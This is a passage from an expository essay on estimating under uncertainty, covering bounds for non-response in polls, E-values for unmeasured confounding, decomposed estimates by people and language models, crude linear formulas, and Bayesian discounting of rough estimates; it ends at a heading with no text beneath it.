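Pollsters see their mistakes at every election and have strong reasons to correct them, which probably explains why their errors have favoured neither party over the long run. People who estimate the number of alien civilisations or the chance of catastrophe from AI never see a result. It seems reasonable to expect their margins to be worse, but nobody can measure this directly.

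The measured cases also can't show that every margin is too narrow. Most involve forecasters who left sources of error out of the calculation. Sandberg and colleagues instead gave the origin of life a spread of 50 orders of magnitude, which their critics think was far too wide.

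## What can be concluded when an input is unknown but bounded?

A forecaster who can't borrow a correction factor can still calculate how far an unmeasured input could move the estimate, provided the input has known limits. The filter company knocked on 2,500 doors and got 1,000 answers, of which 20% were yes. The share of the other 1,500 households that would have said yes is unknown, but it must be between 0% and 100%. The share of yeses among all 2,500 is therefore between 8%, if all 1,500 would have said no, and 68%, if all would have said yes.

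Economists call this kind of reasoning *partial identification*. It starts from the law of total probability, by which the share in a whole population is the average of the shares in its parts, weighted by their size:

share of all households = (share of those who answer × response rate) + (share of those who don't × non-response rate)

The survey estimates the first share and both rates, but it contains no information about the households that don't answer. Setting their share to 0% gives the lower limit and setting it to 100% gives the upper one. The values from one limit to the other form the *identified set*, which contains every value consistent with the data and the assumptions. Its width is the upper limit minus the lower:

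(20% × 40% + 60%) − (20% × 40%) = 60%

The answers cancel out when the lower limit is subtracted from the upper, so with no assumptions the width always equals the non-response rate. If the company approached a hundred times as many households and 40% again answered, it would know both limits more precisely, but they would still be 60 points apart. The data also don't show where between the limits the true value lies, so treating the middle as more likely than the ends adds a premise.

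The wider range affects the company's decision. Its case for going ahead was that sales would reach the break-even point of 15,000 filters even if only 17.5% of households said yes and only 10% of those bought. If the true share of yeses is 8%, sales could be as low as 8,000. To go ahead anyway, the company would have to believe that at least 12% of the silent households would have said yes, compared with 20% of those who answered. That is still a guess, but it is easier to argue about than the whole forecast.

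For the Drake equation, using only the range of each input gives Crichton's answer, anywhere from practically no civilizations to billions. Sandberg and colleagues got a more informative result only by assigning probabilities within the ranges. Some quantities have no bounds. Manski points out that if an outcome could take any value, data on the people observed put no limits on the average for everyone.

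### A poll with a 1.4% response rate

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply the method to a national poll that the New York Times and Siena College conducted around 1 July 2024. The pollsters made more than 190,000 calls to more than 113,000 registered voters, of whom 1,532 (about 1.4%) responded. Of those, 49% chose Donald Trump, 41% chose Joe Biden and 10% didn't know or refused to say. Excluding the last group, Trump had 54.4%. The published margin of error, which allows for weighting, was 2.8 points.

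With no assumption about the other 98.6% of voters, Trump's share could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.4%. Dominitz and Manski also express this as a single margin. They start from the *mean squared error*, the average squared gap between an estimate and the truth, which is the variance from sampling plus the square of the bias. Their *total margin of error* is the square root of the largest mean squared error that the assumptions allow. If there are no assumptions about non-respondents and N people respond, it is

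½ × √(response rate² ÷ N + non-response rate²)

The first term under the root comes from sampling and shrinks as N grows, but the second comes from non-response and does not. The poll's total margin is 49.3 points, and it would still be 49.3 with an unlimited number of respondents. The midpoint of the identified set minimises this margin, so the poll's result becomes 50.1% plus or minus 49.3, which is only slightly narrower than the 50% plus or minus 50 that anyone could give without a poll.

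The total margin is not directly comparable to the published one, because pollsters multiply the standard error by 1.96 and Dominitz and Manski don't. If non-respondents were exactly like respondents, the total margin would be about 1.3 points.

The range would have been wide even when more people answered polls. In 1997, 36% of people responded to the Pew Research Center's telephone polls, compared with 9% in 2016. With no assumptions about non-respondents, the 1997 range would still have been 64 points wide, too wide to show who was ahead in any normal election. Weighting the sample to match the population doesn't help, because it works only if respondents and non-respondents within each group vote alike, which the calculation does not assume.

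So the poll can identify a leader only with an assumption about non-respondents. One of several that Dominitz and Manski try is that between 30% and 70% of non-respondents back Trump, because about two thirds of registered voters identify with a party and they split almost evenly between the two. This reduces the total margin to 19.7 points. But the party identification figures come from a Pew survey with a 4% response rate, so non-response could also make these limits wrong.

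In another poll, Biden was trailing, and supporters of a trailing candidate may be less willing to respond. If Trump's share among non-respondents was between 0 and 10 points lower than among respondents, the midpoint of his estimated share falls to 49.5%, with a total margin of error of 5.1 points. The poll originally showed Trump clearly ahead, but under this assumption it shows a tie.

Their formula also covers a pollster who has no view about the direction of the difference. If Trump's share among non-respondents is within d points of his share among respondents, his overall share is

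54.4% ± d × 0.986

If d is 5 points, the range is 49.5% to 59.4%, which includes a narrow Biden lead. Trump is certain to be ahead only if d is less than about 4.5. The table leaves out sampling error. If we also subtract the published sampling margin of 2.8 points, we can be confident of his lead only if d is less than about 1.7.

| Assumption about voters who didn't respond | Trump's possible share | Width in points |
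|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% to 99.4% | 98.6 |
| Between 30% and 70% of them back Trump | 30.3% to 69.8% | 39.4 |
| Trump's share among them is 0 to 10 points lower | 44.6% to 54.4% | 9.9 |
| Trump's share among them is within 5 points either way | 49.5% to 59.4% | 9.9 |
| They are the same as respondents | 54.4% | 0 |

The average errors of polls since 2016 have been about 1.5 to 2.5 points in one party's share, in either direction. A difference of 4.5 points would be nearly twice the largest of these averages, so it seems reasonable to think that Trump was ahead among registered voters at the time. No election tested this, because Biden left the race three weeks later. But a single poll can be off by more than the average, and this reasoning assumes that the next poll will resemble earlier ones. Dominitz and Manski are wary of treating polls as random draws from an imaginary population of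 polls, an idea they describe as long controversial.

Pollsters could also bound errors other than non-response. For turnout, for example, they would set limits on the share of respondents who won't vote and the share of supposedly unlikely voters who will. Dominitz and Manski recommend that pollsters routinely publish a total margin of error. It would be much larger than the usual margin, and readers could see which assumptions it depends on.

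### The price of a precise answer

Going down the table, the ranges mostly get narrower and the assumptions get harder to defend. Conclusions become less believable as a researcher assumes more, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He recommends working out what follows from assumptions that almost anyone would accept, then adding stronger ones to see how much each contributes. People who disagree about the stronger assumptions can still agree on the wider range that follows from the weaker ones.

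Much research instead presents exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions, a practice that *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) criticises. Its main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates how proposed American laws would affect the federal budget. In March 2010, the CBO's director told Congress in a 25-page letter that the health care reform known as Obamacare would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The letter gave no margin of error, although the result depended on how patients, doctors, employers and insurers would react to a complicated law. For the following decade, it gave the reduction only as a "broad range", from a quarter to a half of one percent of national income.

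Uncertainty grows with time, but it can't jump from zero to a factor of two at the end of year ten. Manski thinks the director knew the ten-year figure was rough but felt bound by the office's custom. In 1996, an economist wrote of similar estimates for tax changes that analysts could often honestly report half or twice the published number.

The usual defence of such precision is that decision-makers want it. Manski repeats a story, possibly apocryphal, in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replies, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." When Manski presented his first results on bounds in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Manski replies that most people make sensible probabilistic predictions when researchers ask for them, and he sees no reason why policymakers would do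 worse.

Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, considers two better arguments for reporting a single number. Working with one scenario takes less effort than working with many, and a number that everybody accepts can help people coordinate. He agrees that these arguments have some force in limited situations. But a simple decision based on a wrong number can be worse than a difficult one based on a range, and he worries that the CBO's reputation will eventually suffer. He suggests that it publish a low and a high estimate for each bill.

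Researchers can also get a precise answer by changing the question. Suppose a scholarship goes to every student above a certain exam mark. Comparing students just above and just below the mark gives a credible estimate of the scholarship's effect on them, but reveals little about students far from the mark, who may be the ones a government wants to help. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, says that such research sacrifices relevance for certitude. The filter company would do the same if it accurately reported that about 20% of people who answer surveys say they would buy a filter.

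### Are honest bounds too wide to use?

In 1954, the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a worst-case calculation for surveys with missing answers. Cochran later played it down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. His objection applies to the 2024 poll, where the range is 0.8% to 99.4%. Nobody can plan a campaign around that range, and publishing it would only warn the public how uncertain the poll is.

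Many researchers therefore get a single estimate by assuming that data are *missing at random*, meaning that whether an answer is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible except in ideal randomised experiments, and the vaccination surveys show that it can be badly wrong. His answer to Cochran is that researchers should accept a wide range if credible assumptions don't support a stronger conclusion.

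Ranges often narrow a lot with modest assumptions, however. Manski imagines a study of patients treated by three clinicians, where missing information leaves a range for the survival rate in each case:

- 40% to 70% for the first clinician's patients
- 20% to 60% for the second's
- 50% to 100% for the third's

If the true survival rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie inside all three ranges, which puts it between 50% and 60%. The researcher can conclude this without knowing the exact rate or why data are missing. The widest range sets the lower limit, and the narrowest doesn't affect the result. If the ranges hadn't overlapped and the samples were large, the researcher would have learned that the assumption of equal rates was false.

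A bound is also a premise. Assuming that between 30% and 70% of non-respondents back Trump means treating 71% as impossible. The limits of 0% and 100% are safe because a share of a group can't fall outside them, but any narrower range is only as credible as the argument for its limits.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

The filter company's 12% and the poll's 4.5 points are thresholds for how extreme the unmeasured factor would have to be to change the conclusion, not estimates of that factor. The same reasoning played a large part in the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer.

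By the 1950s, several studies had found that smokers were far more likely to get lung cancer. But nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke, so something other than smoking might have explained the difference. In *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that smokers and non-smokers might differ genetically. If the same genes made people want to smoke and made them prone to cancer, smokers would get more cancer even if cigarettes were harmless. Fisher accepted that genes couldn't explain why lung cancer was becoming more common, but said he had never expected them to.

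Epidemiologists call a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome a *confounder*, or an *unmeasured confounder* if the study has no data on it. Nobody in 1959 could measure the genes Fisher proposed, but the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out how strong the genes' influence would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

Suppose smoking is harmless and a hidden trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. If a share s of smokers and a share n of non-smokers have the trait, the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is

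(1 + (r − 1) × s) ÷ (1 + (r − 1) × n)

This *risk ratio* cannot be larger than either r or s ÷ n. Cornfield and colleagues put the observed ratio at about nine. To account for that ratio by itself, the trait would have to multiply the risk of cancer at least ninefold and be at least nine times as common among smokers.

A trait nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers still couldn't fully explain a ninefold difference in cancer risk. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers had the trait, and it made cancer a hundred times as likely, the ratio would be only 8.3. If every smoker and 10% of non-smokers had it, it would need to multiply the risk by 81 to produce a ratio of nine. For heavy smokers, the observed ratio was about 60. To explain that, the trait would have to be at least 60 times as common among them as among non-smokers, so no more than one non-smoker in 60 could have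 it.

The calculation doesn't rule out such a trait, but it replaces the vague suggestion that something else might be responsible with a specific, demanding requirement, and no known gene comes close to satisfying it. The statistician Milo Schield considers the argument critical to the case that smoking causes cancer. In 1965, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before calling an association causal, and he put the strength of the association first.

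### The E-value

Cornfield's argument concerned a trait that people either have or lack. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, use a more general version that covers any number of unmeasured confounders of any type. It needs two numbers. One, a, is the largest factor by which the confounders could multiply the risk of the outcome. The other, b, is the largest factor by which any level of them could be more common in one group than in the other. Together, they can inflate a risk ratio by at most

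a × b ÷ (a + b − 1)

In one study of infant deaths, babies who were fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as babies who were exclusively breastfed, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 8.7. The researchers adjusted for income and education but not for whether the mother smoked. If smoking quadruples the risk of death and is twice as common among mothers who use formula, it can inflate the ratio by at most a factor of (4 × 2) ÷ (4 + 2 − 1), or 1.6. Dividing by 1.6 leaves a ratio of 2.4, with an interval of 1.1 to 5.4, so under these assumptions smoking couldn't explain the whole difference.

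A researcher could choose a and b to make her result look solid. To avoid this, VanderWeele and Ding set the two equal and calculate how large they would have to be to explain away the result entirely. They call the answer the *E-value*. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value for the infant deaths is 7.2, which means that unmeasured confounders could explain the association between formula feeding and death if they were linked to both by factors of 7.2. If one link is weaker, the other has to be stronger. To account for sampling error, VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1, which gives 3.0 here.

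A separate report found that breastfed children had 0.8 times the risk of leukaemia. For ratios below 1, the formula uses the inverse, which here is 1.25. The E-value is 1.8, or 1.4 for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. VanderWeele and Ding think a confounder that strong is quite plausible, so the evidence that breastfeeding prevents leukaemia is much weaker. In a study of 187,783 men, the E-value for smoking and lung cancer deaths was 20.9, or 15.9 for the end of the interval closest to 1.

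The E-value depends on the size of the effect, so more data can't raise it much. A huge study of a small effect may rule out chance almost completely, but a weak confounder could still explain the result. The Facebook vaccination survey had a similar weakness.

Researchers still use Cornfield's approach. *The impossible confounder* (2025) applies it to the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines. It assumes that a hidden trait is between 1.1 and 10 times as common among vaccinated people and calculates how strongly the trait would have to affect the disease. The paper requires only that the product of these two factors be at least as large as the observed ratio, a much easier condition to meet than Cornfield's. A trait with threefold links to both vaccination and the disease would pass this test for a ninefold ratio, even though it can inflate a ratio by a factor of at most 1.8.

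### What the critics say

The E-value is calculated from the risk ratio alone. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies*, conclude that it adds nothing to the original estimate and that no general rule can define a small one. The first conclusion is true of the arithmetic, but the E-value does turn a risk ratio into a question that someone who knows the subject can try to answer, though it is more doubtful that they can answer it well.

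Critics disagree about which way the E-value misleads. Ioannidis and his co-authors worry that dozens of weak confounders could add up to a strong one, so a high E-value may be falsely reassuring. Others worry that a low E-value makes sound studies look fragile, because adjusting for related factors such as age and sex often removes part of an unmeasured factor's influence. One group of critics called calculating E-values for unknown confounders "unwarranted paranoia", because epidemiologists have rarely had to abandon a plausible finding after discovering a new confounder.

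Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, argue that E-values can be either. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether those who had taken certain painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis later. The records included 14 possible confounders. They assumed that there were no others, so they could hide some or all of the 14 and compare the result with the right answer.

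The risk ratio was 1.24 with all 14 confounders hidden and 1.15 with all of them included, so the confounders had inflated the result by only about 7%. The E-value for 1.24 is 1.79, but Sjölander and Greenland calculated that the two factors measuring the hidden confounders' true strength were 9.93 and 261. A reader who compared those figures with 1.79 would have dismissed the result, although most of it was real.

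The factors are so large because each is a maximum over every combination of the 14 variables. Some combinations, such as an unusual cancer in someone of a particular age, occupation and medical history, are very rare and can have an extreme ratio while barely affecting the average. With factors of 9.93 and 261, the formula's worst case is that the painkillers reduce the risk by 87%, but the bias from real confounders may be much smaller. A high E-value, such as 5, can also reassure people wrongly, because ordinary medical variables can have combined factors of 10 and 261.

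VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that several unmeasured confounders together can explain away a result even when its E-value is large. They say researchers who know of three or four important confounders they can't measure are using the wrong data. They think the method works best when there is a single known unmeasured confounder, or when researchers have adjusted for every confounder they know of. They also suggest comparing the E-value with the links between the outcome and the factors the study measured. If age, income and education all have links below 2 with the outcome, an unknown factor with a link of 7 would be surprising.

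Researchers have used E-values unevenly. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that reported 516 E-values by the end of 2018. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions, and only 34 named a specific confounder that they had not measured. Researchers may be more likely to report an E-value when it is large. But papers without E-values were hardly more careful, since 52 of 69 from the same journals did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

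## When is a rough estimate better than none?

People who refuse to calculate still have to decide, and most rely on a guess that nobody else can check. The blogger Scott Alexander defends invented numbers on this ground in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (Slate Star Codex, 2013). He describes a student at a workshop who refused to estimate the chance that a computer would break down in a given month, because any figure would be a guess. Alexander replies that even a bad guess is informative. Someone who says 5% when the truth is 20% is wrong by a factor of four, but has correctly told the listener that a breakdown is unlikely.

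Alexander admits that beating no information is a low bar, and that a rough calculation also has to beat intuition. His main example is a puzzle about breast cancer screening. In a common version, 1% of the women screened have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and about 95 without it test positive, so a woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most doctors say about 80%.

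Suppose a doctor has forgotten how common the disease is. If she guesses 3%, the same arithmetic gives 20%, and if she guesses 0.3%, it gives 2.4%. Both answers are wrong by a factor of about three, while the intuitive answer is wrong by a factor of ten. But she had to guess only one input, and she could use Bayes' rule to combine it with the other two. Someone who has to guess every input and decide how to combine them can't assume that the calculation will be more accurate than intuition.

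### Breaking a quantity into parts

Psychologists have tested rough estimates by asking people for quantities they don't know. Some people answer directly, while others use *decomposition*, estimating several parts that the researchers then multiply together. *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) describes such a test on 151 people. Decomposition improved their judgments, especially on subjects they knew little about.

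MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that breaking an estimate into parts helps more when the number is large. They thought people with no feel for millions or billions would guess a smaller, more familiar number, and that estimating smaller parts would help them avoid this. To check, they went back to a 1988 experiment by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic. On six problems with answers above ten million and wide disagreement among the participants, such as how many cigarettes or imported cars Americans buy, the typical direct estimate was wrong by a factor of 99 and the typical decomposed estimate by a factor of 3. On five more ordinary problems, such as the number of physicians, direct estimates were slightly better, with a typical error factor of 1.8 against 2.3 for decomposed ones.

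They then ran a new experiment with 280 people and ten problems. An error of 5 in the table means the typical estimate was five times too high or too low.

| Quantity (for the US unless stated) | Correct answer | Error, direct | Error, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
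| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

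Decomposition helped with five of the six large quantities, although the gains for shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the overall gain as roughly 20-fold, but they subtracted one error from the other, and dividing is more natural for errors measured as factors. Across the six problems, the average error fell from a factor of 27 to about 6, a gain of less than five-fold. Across the four small quantities, the average error rose from about 3 to about 6, almost entirely because of the estimates for Argentine immigrants and bank failures.

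Decomposition went wrong on the Argentine problem because the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. Participants disagreed about each part as much as they did about the final answer, and the typical participant got one part, the American population, wrong by a factor of two. Multiplying the parts then compounded these errors, as in the Drake equation. If four parts are each accurate to within a factor of 2, their product is accurate only to within a factor of 4, even if the errors are independent. Decomposing is therefore worthwhile only if a direct guess would be worse than that.

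MacGregor and Armstrong recommend breaking an estimate into parts only when people are very unsure of the answer, the answer probably has seven or more digits, and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Ten problems are weak evidence for a cut-off at seven digits, and the researchers moved it slightly after seeing the older data. The condition about the parts is better supported because it follows from the arithmetic.

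In these studies, the researchers chose the parts, but Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, trained people to devise their own steps for checking a number that someone had given them. People could learn to do this, but a wrong fact in one step could seriously bias the result.

Decomposition can also help with probabilities. To judge whether a statement is true, someone can estimate how likely it would be if some related condition held and if it didn't, then average the two answers, weighting them by how likely the condition is. Graduate business students who did this on 32 general knowledge questions were more consistent and more accurate than when they answered directly, according to *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*. The averaging reduced random errors and made their answers less extreme. Averaging is less risky than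 multiplying a chain of estimates, because an average can't be further from the truth than the worst estimate in it.

### Do language models benefit?

Similar recent tests on language models have had mixed results. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an AI system wrote three to five sub-questions for each of 500 questions about future events. It researched and forecast the sub-questions first, then used the results in its main forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The improvement appeared in 94% of random resamplings of the questions, so it is probably real. But the sub-questions also brought in more research, some of it two days newer, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the extra information from the benefit of splitting up the question.

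Asking a model to break a question into parts, without giving it new information, seems to do little. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models and 100 questions. Prompts that asked for a breakdown of the event or a chain of rough estimates worsened the Brier score by 0.007 and 0.008 respectively, while asking how often similar events had happened before improved it by about 0.011. All three differences could be due to chance. A prompt that told the models to reason with Bayes' rule clearly hurt, worsening the score by 0.030. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

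Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested 15 models on questions much like MacGregor and Armstrong's. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the switch at about two million. MacGregor and Armstrong expected the same mistake from people. Giving teams of models ready-made templates for decomposing a problem reduced the average error by about 5%, but this gain did not hold up after the researchers corrected for the number of changes they had tested.

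When the models instead chose their own factors and a program multiplied them, the average error grew by a factor of about 3.5. The share of answers more than 100 times too high or too low rose from 52% to 67%. The arithmetic was correct, but the models had chosen the wrong factors, and multiplying several wrong factors can give an answer further from the truth than a single wrong intuitive guess. The models were small and ran without extended reasoning, so the result may not apply to the strongest systems.

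Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, found another problem with choosing the parts. They asked models to name in advance the factual questions their forecasts would depend on, then had them make many forecasts of the same event and recorded where those forecasts disagreed. When the event was Frontier Airlines going bankrupt, one model named the company's cash reserves. If all the forecasts take the same view of the reserves, that factor can't explain why they differ, but they might differ on how much a rival's recent bankruptcy matters. The advance lists matched the real disagreements less often than a random shuffle of the same items would have. However, disagreement is only a partial guide to what matters, because the forecasts can all agree on a factor and all be wrong about it.

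### Crude formulas against expert judgement

A forecaster may know which factors matter without knowing how much weight each deserves. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that the weights hardly matter. His formulas put the factors on a common scale, multiply each by a weight and add up the results. Statisticians normally fit the weights to past data. Dawes instead made them all equal, or picked them at random but kept each factor's direction, so that better exam results, for example, always counted in a student's favour.

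The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and what happened, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Dawes tested the fitted formulas on cases he had not used to fit them.

| What they predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
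| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges in every row and beat the fitted weights in all but the psychiatric example, which had data on 861 patients. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 to 20 past cases per factor before they do better than equal ones. With less data, the fitting picks up too much noise.

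Changing the weights makes little difference because formulas that use the same factors in the same direction tend to rank cases similarly. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8. Human judges do worse because they are bad at combining factors, though they are good at choosing them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and rated the overall severity. These ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did. Dawes and a colleague concluded that the skill lies in picking the right variables, after which it is enough to "know how to add".

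Robyn Dawes's best-known formula predicts how happy a couple are from how often they have sex minus how often they argue. Tim Harford's *The surprising power of simple predictions* (2026) reports that 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex.

Dawes's results are good evidence that crude formulas can rank similar options on known facts, but weak evidence that they can estimate the probability of something that has never happened. He invented the weights but applied them to measured factors, such as exam scores and the number of arguments, whereas the factors in the Drake equation are themselves unknown. A correlation also shows only whether a formula puts cases in roughly the right order, so an equal-weight formula can help a university choose between applicants without revealing what share of them will finish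 the degree. Even a formula with a correlation of 0.48 accounts for only 23% of the variation in the lecturers' ratings.

### How much weight should a rough number get?

A number may seem better founded than it is. One reader of Alexander's post said he would take "a fairly small chance" of a computer breaking down as a casual remark, but would assume "a 0.05 probability" came from a technical manual or an expert. Alexander agreed that people should label invented numbers as invented.

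MacGregor and Armstrong describe a mistake that a rough estimate could have caught. Because of a typing error, the 1975 study reported that a Philadelphia radio station had received 66.5 billion cards in a contest, instead of 66.5 million. Other papers repeated the wrong number without question, although it works out at about 300 cards for every American.

The people who produce estimates overrate their accuracy too. In the 1994 experiment, those who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. Those who used decomposition, breaking the problem into parts, expected 33%, and 9% were. Decomposition made people a little less overconfident but no more likely to get within 10%.

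One remedy is to give rougher estimates less influence. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, sets out a method. Karnofsky objected to donors who multiplied several guesses, got a huge figure for the good a charity does per dollar, and gave to the charity with the highest one. He compares this to preferring a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

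The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate avoids this mistake by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. With the same rule, the restaurant with three reviews would score 3.97 and the one with 200 would score 4.70.

Karnofsky's general method starts with a prior for how much good such actions usually do, with mean m and standard deviation s. A new estimate x has an error with standard deviation e. If both follow the bell curve, Bayes' rule gives

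adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

The adjusted estimate averages the prior and the new estimate, weighting each by its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance. Suppose the prior is 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and someone calculates that a new charity is worth 100.

| New estimate | Its weight, if the prior's weight is 1 | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ± 1 | 1 | 50.5 |
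| 100 ± 10 | 0.01 | 1.98 |
| 100 ± 100 | 0.0001 | 1.01 |

An estimate as rough as 100 ± 100 barely changes the donor's mind, and extravagant claims with no support change it even less. If the prior is 0 ± 1 and the claim is X ± X, the formula gives a revised estimate of X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claimed value of 10 and about 0.001 for a claimed value of 1,000. Karnofsky thinks this is the right response to someone who promises an enormous benefit for a small payment and offers no evidence.

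The adjustment also helps with the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the best-looking option to be one that somebody overestimated. If ten charities are all worth 1 and each estimate has a typical error of 1, the highest estimate will average about 2.5. Karnofsky didn't mention the curse directly, but the blog Coverage Critic (2019) notes the connection.

But s and e are usually guesses too. A reader of Karnofsky's post showed how much depends on them. He took an estimate that a charity saves a life for $100 and assumed that this was among the best 5% of such charities. The typical charity would then spend about $4,500 per life if costs across the middle 95% of charities vary by a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they vary by a factor of 10.

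The philosopher Toby Ord, co-founder of a rival group of charity advisers, agreed in the comments that donors should adjust rough estimates towards a prior. But he objected that the value of charities doesn't always follow a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale, since some do harm and others save more money than they cost.

His objection matters most for the middle row of the table. Under a prior of 1 ± 1, an estimate of 100 ± 10 is almost impossible, nearly ten standard deviations from what the donor expected. A sensible donor who saw it would start to doubt the prior. If she had allowed a 1% chance that the charity belongs to an unusual group with values of 1 ± 100, the adjusted estimate would rise from about 2 to about 99. The same change would raise the adjusted figure for an estimate of 100 ± 100 only from 1.01 to about 1.5. So the advice to largely ignore very rough estimates holds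 up fairly well, but the advice to discount a good estimate just because it is surprising depends on what the donor assumes about rare cases.

Karnofsky himself doubts that people can usually fill in the formula. He says he trusts his intuitions more than the framework, and that a formula can be less accurate than intuition when it omits most of what he knows. Ord and others replied that he had shown only that donors should calculate expected values properly. Alexander's examples also count against relying on intuition, at least for large numbers. In one experiment he cites, people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

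### The break-even test

A decision-maker can often avoid settling on one number by calculating the probability at which her decision would change and checking whether the plausible range includes it. Some of Alexander's readers called this inverting the model, and one thought anyone who makes up numbers has a duty to do it.

Suppose a precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk of losing L. It is worth buying, on average, if the probability of the loss is above

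break-even probability = C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose a warehouse holds €1,000,000 of stock, and experts put the chance of a ruinous flood during its lifetime anywhere from 0.5% to 20%. A €1,000 pump would prevent the damage, so the break-even probability is 0.1%. The whole range is above that, so the owner should buy the pump without waiting for the experts to agree. If only a €50,000 wall would work, the break-even probability is 5%, which is inside the range, so the range alone doesn't settle whether to build it.

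To decide about the wall, the owner must judge which parts of the range are more likely. If every value is equally probable, the average is about 10% and she should build. If every order of magnitude is equally probable, the average is 5.3%, which only just favours building, and slightly more weight on the low end would reverse the decision. The estimate was good enough for the pump, but it is too rough for the wall because the decision depends on how she weights the range.

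A wide margin between the range and the threshold leaves room for errors in both. If the pump removed only half the risk, the threshold would rise to 0.2%, and the pump would still be worth buying. But if the stock were also worth a tenth as much, the threshold would be 2%, and the experts' range would no longer be enough to decide. The lower end of the range also needs checking, because the decision depends on the experts' reasons for excluding, say, 0.05%.

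The test is easiest to misuse when the possible loss is enormous, because the break-even probability is then close to zero and nearly any range lies above it. Karnofsky describes people who argue that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones, because any imaginable chance of success would justify the cost. They may have a reasonable range for the risk and still have no idea what share of it, r, a donation would remove. If r is unknown over many orders of magnitude, the break-even probability is unknown too. As a rule of thumb for such cases, another of Alexander's readers suggested being wary of any surprising conclusion that depends on a probability below one in 10,000.

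## How can the chance that the model is wrong be put into a forecast?

The warehouse owner could buy the pump without waiting because the experts' lowest figure, 0.5%, was five times the break-even probability. But if all the experts had relied on the same model of the river and that model was wrong, the flood risk might lie well outside their range. Any calculated probability assumes that the reasoning behind it is correct. Forecasters have several ways to allow for the chance that it is wrong, but each needs some information about how models fail.

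### The chance that the argument is flawed

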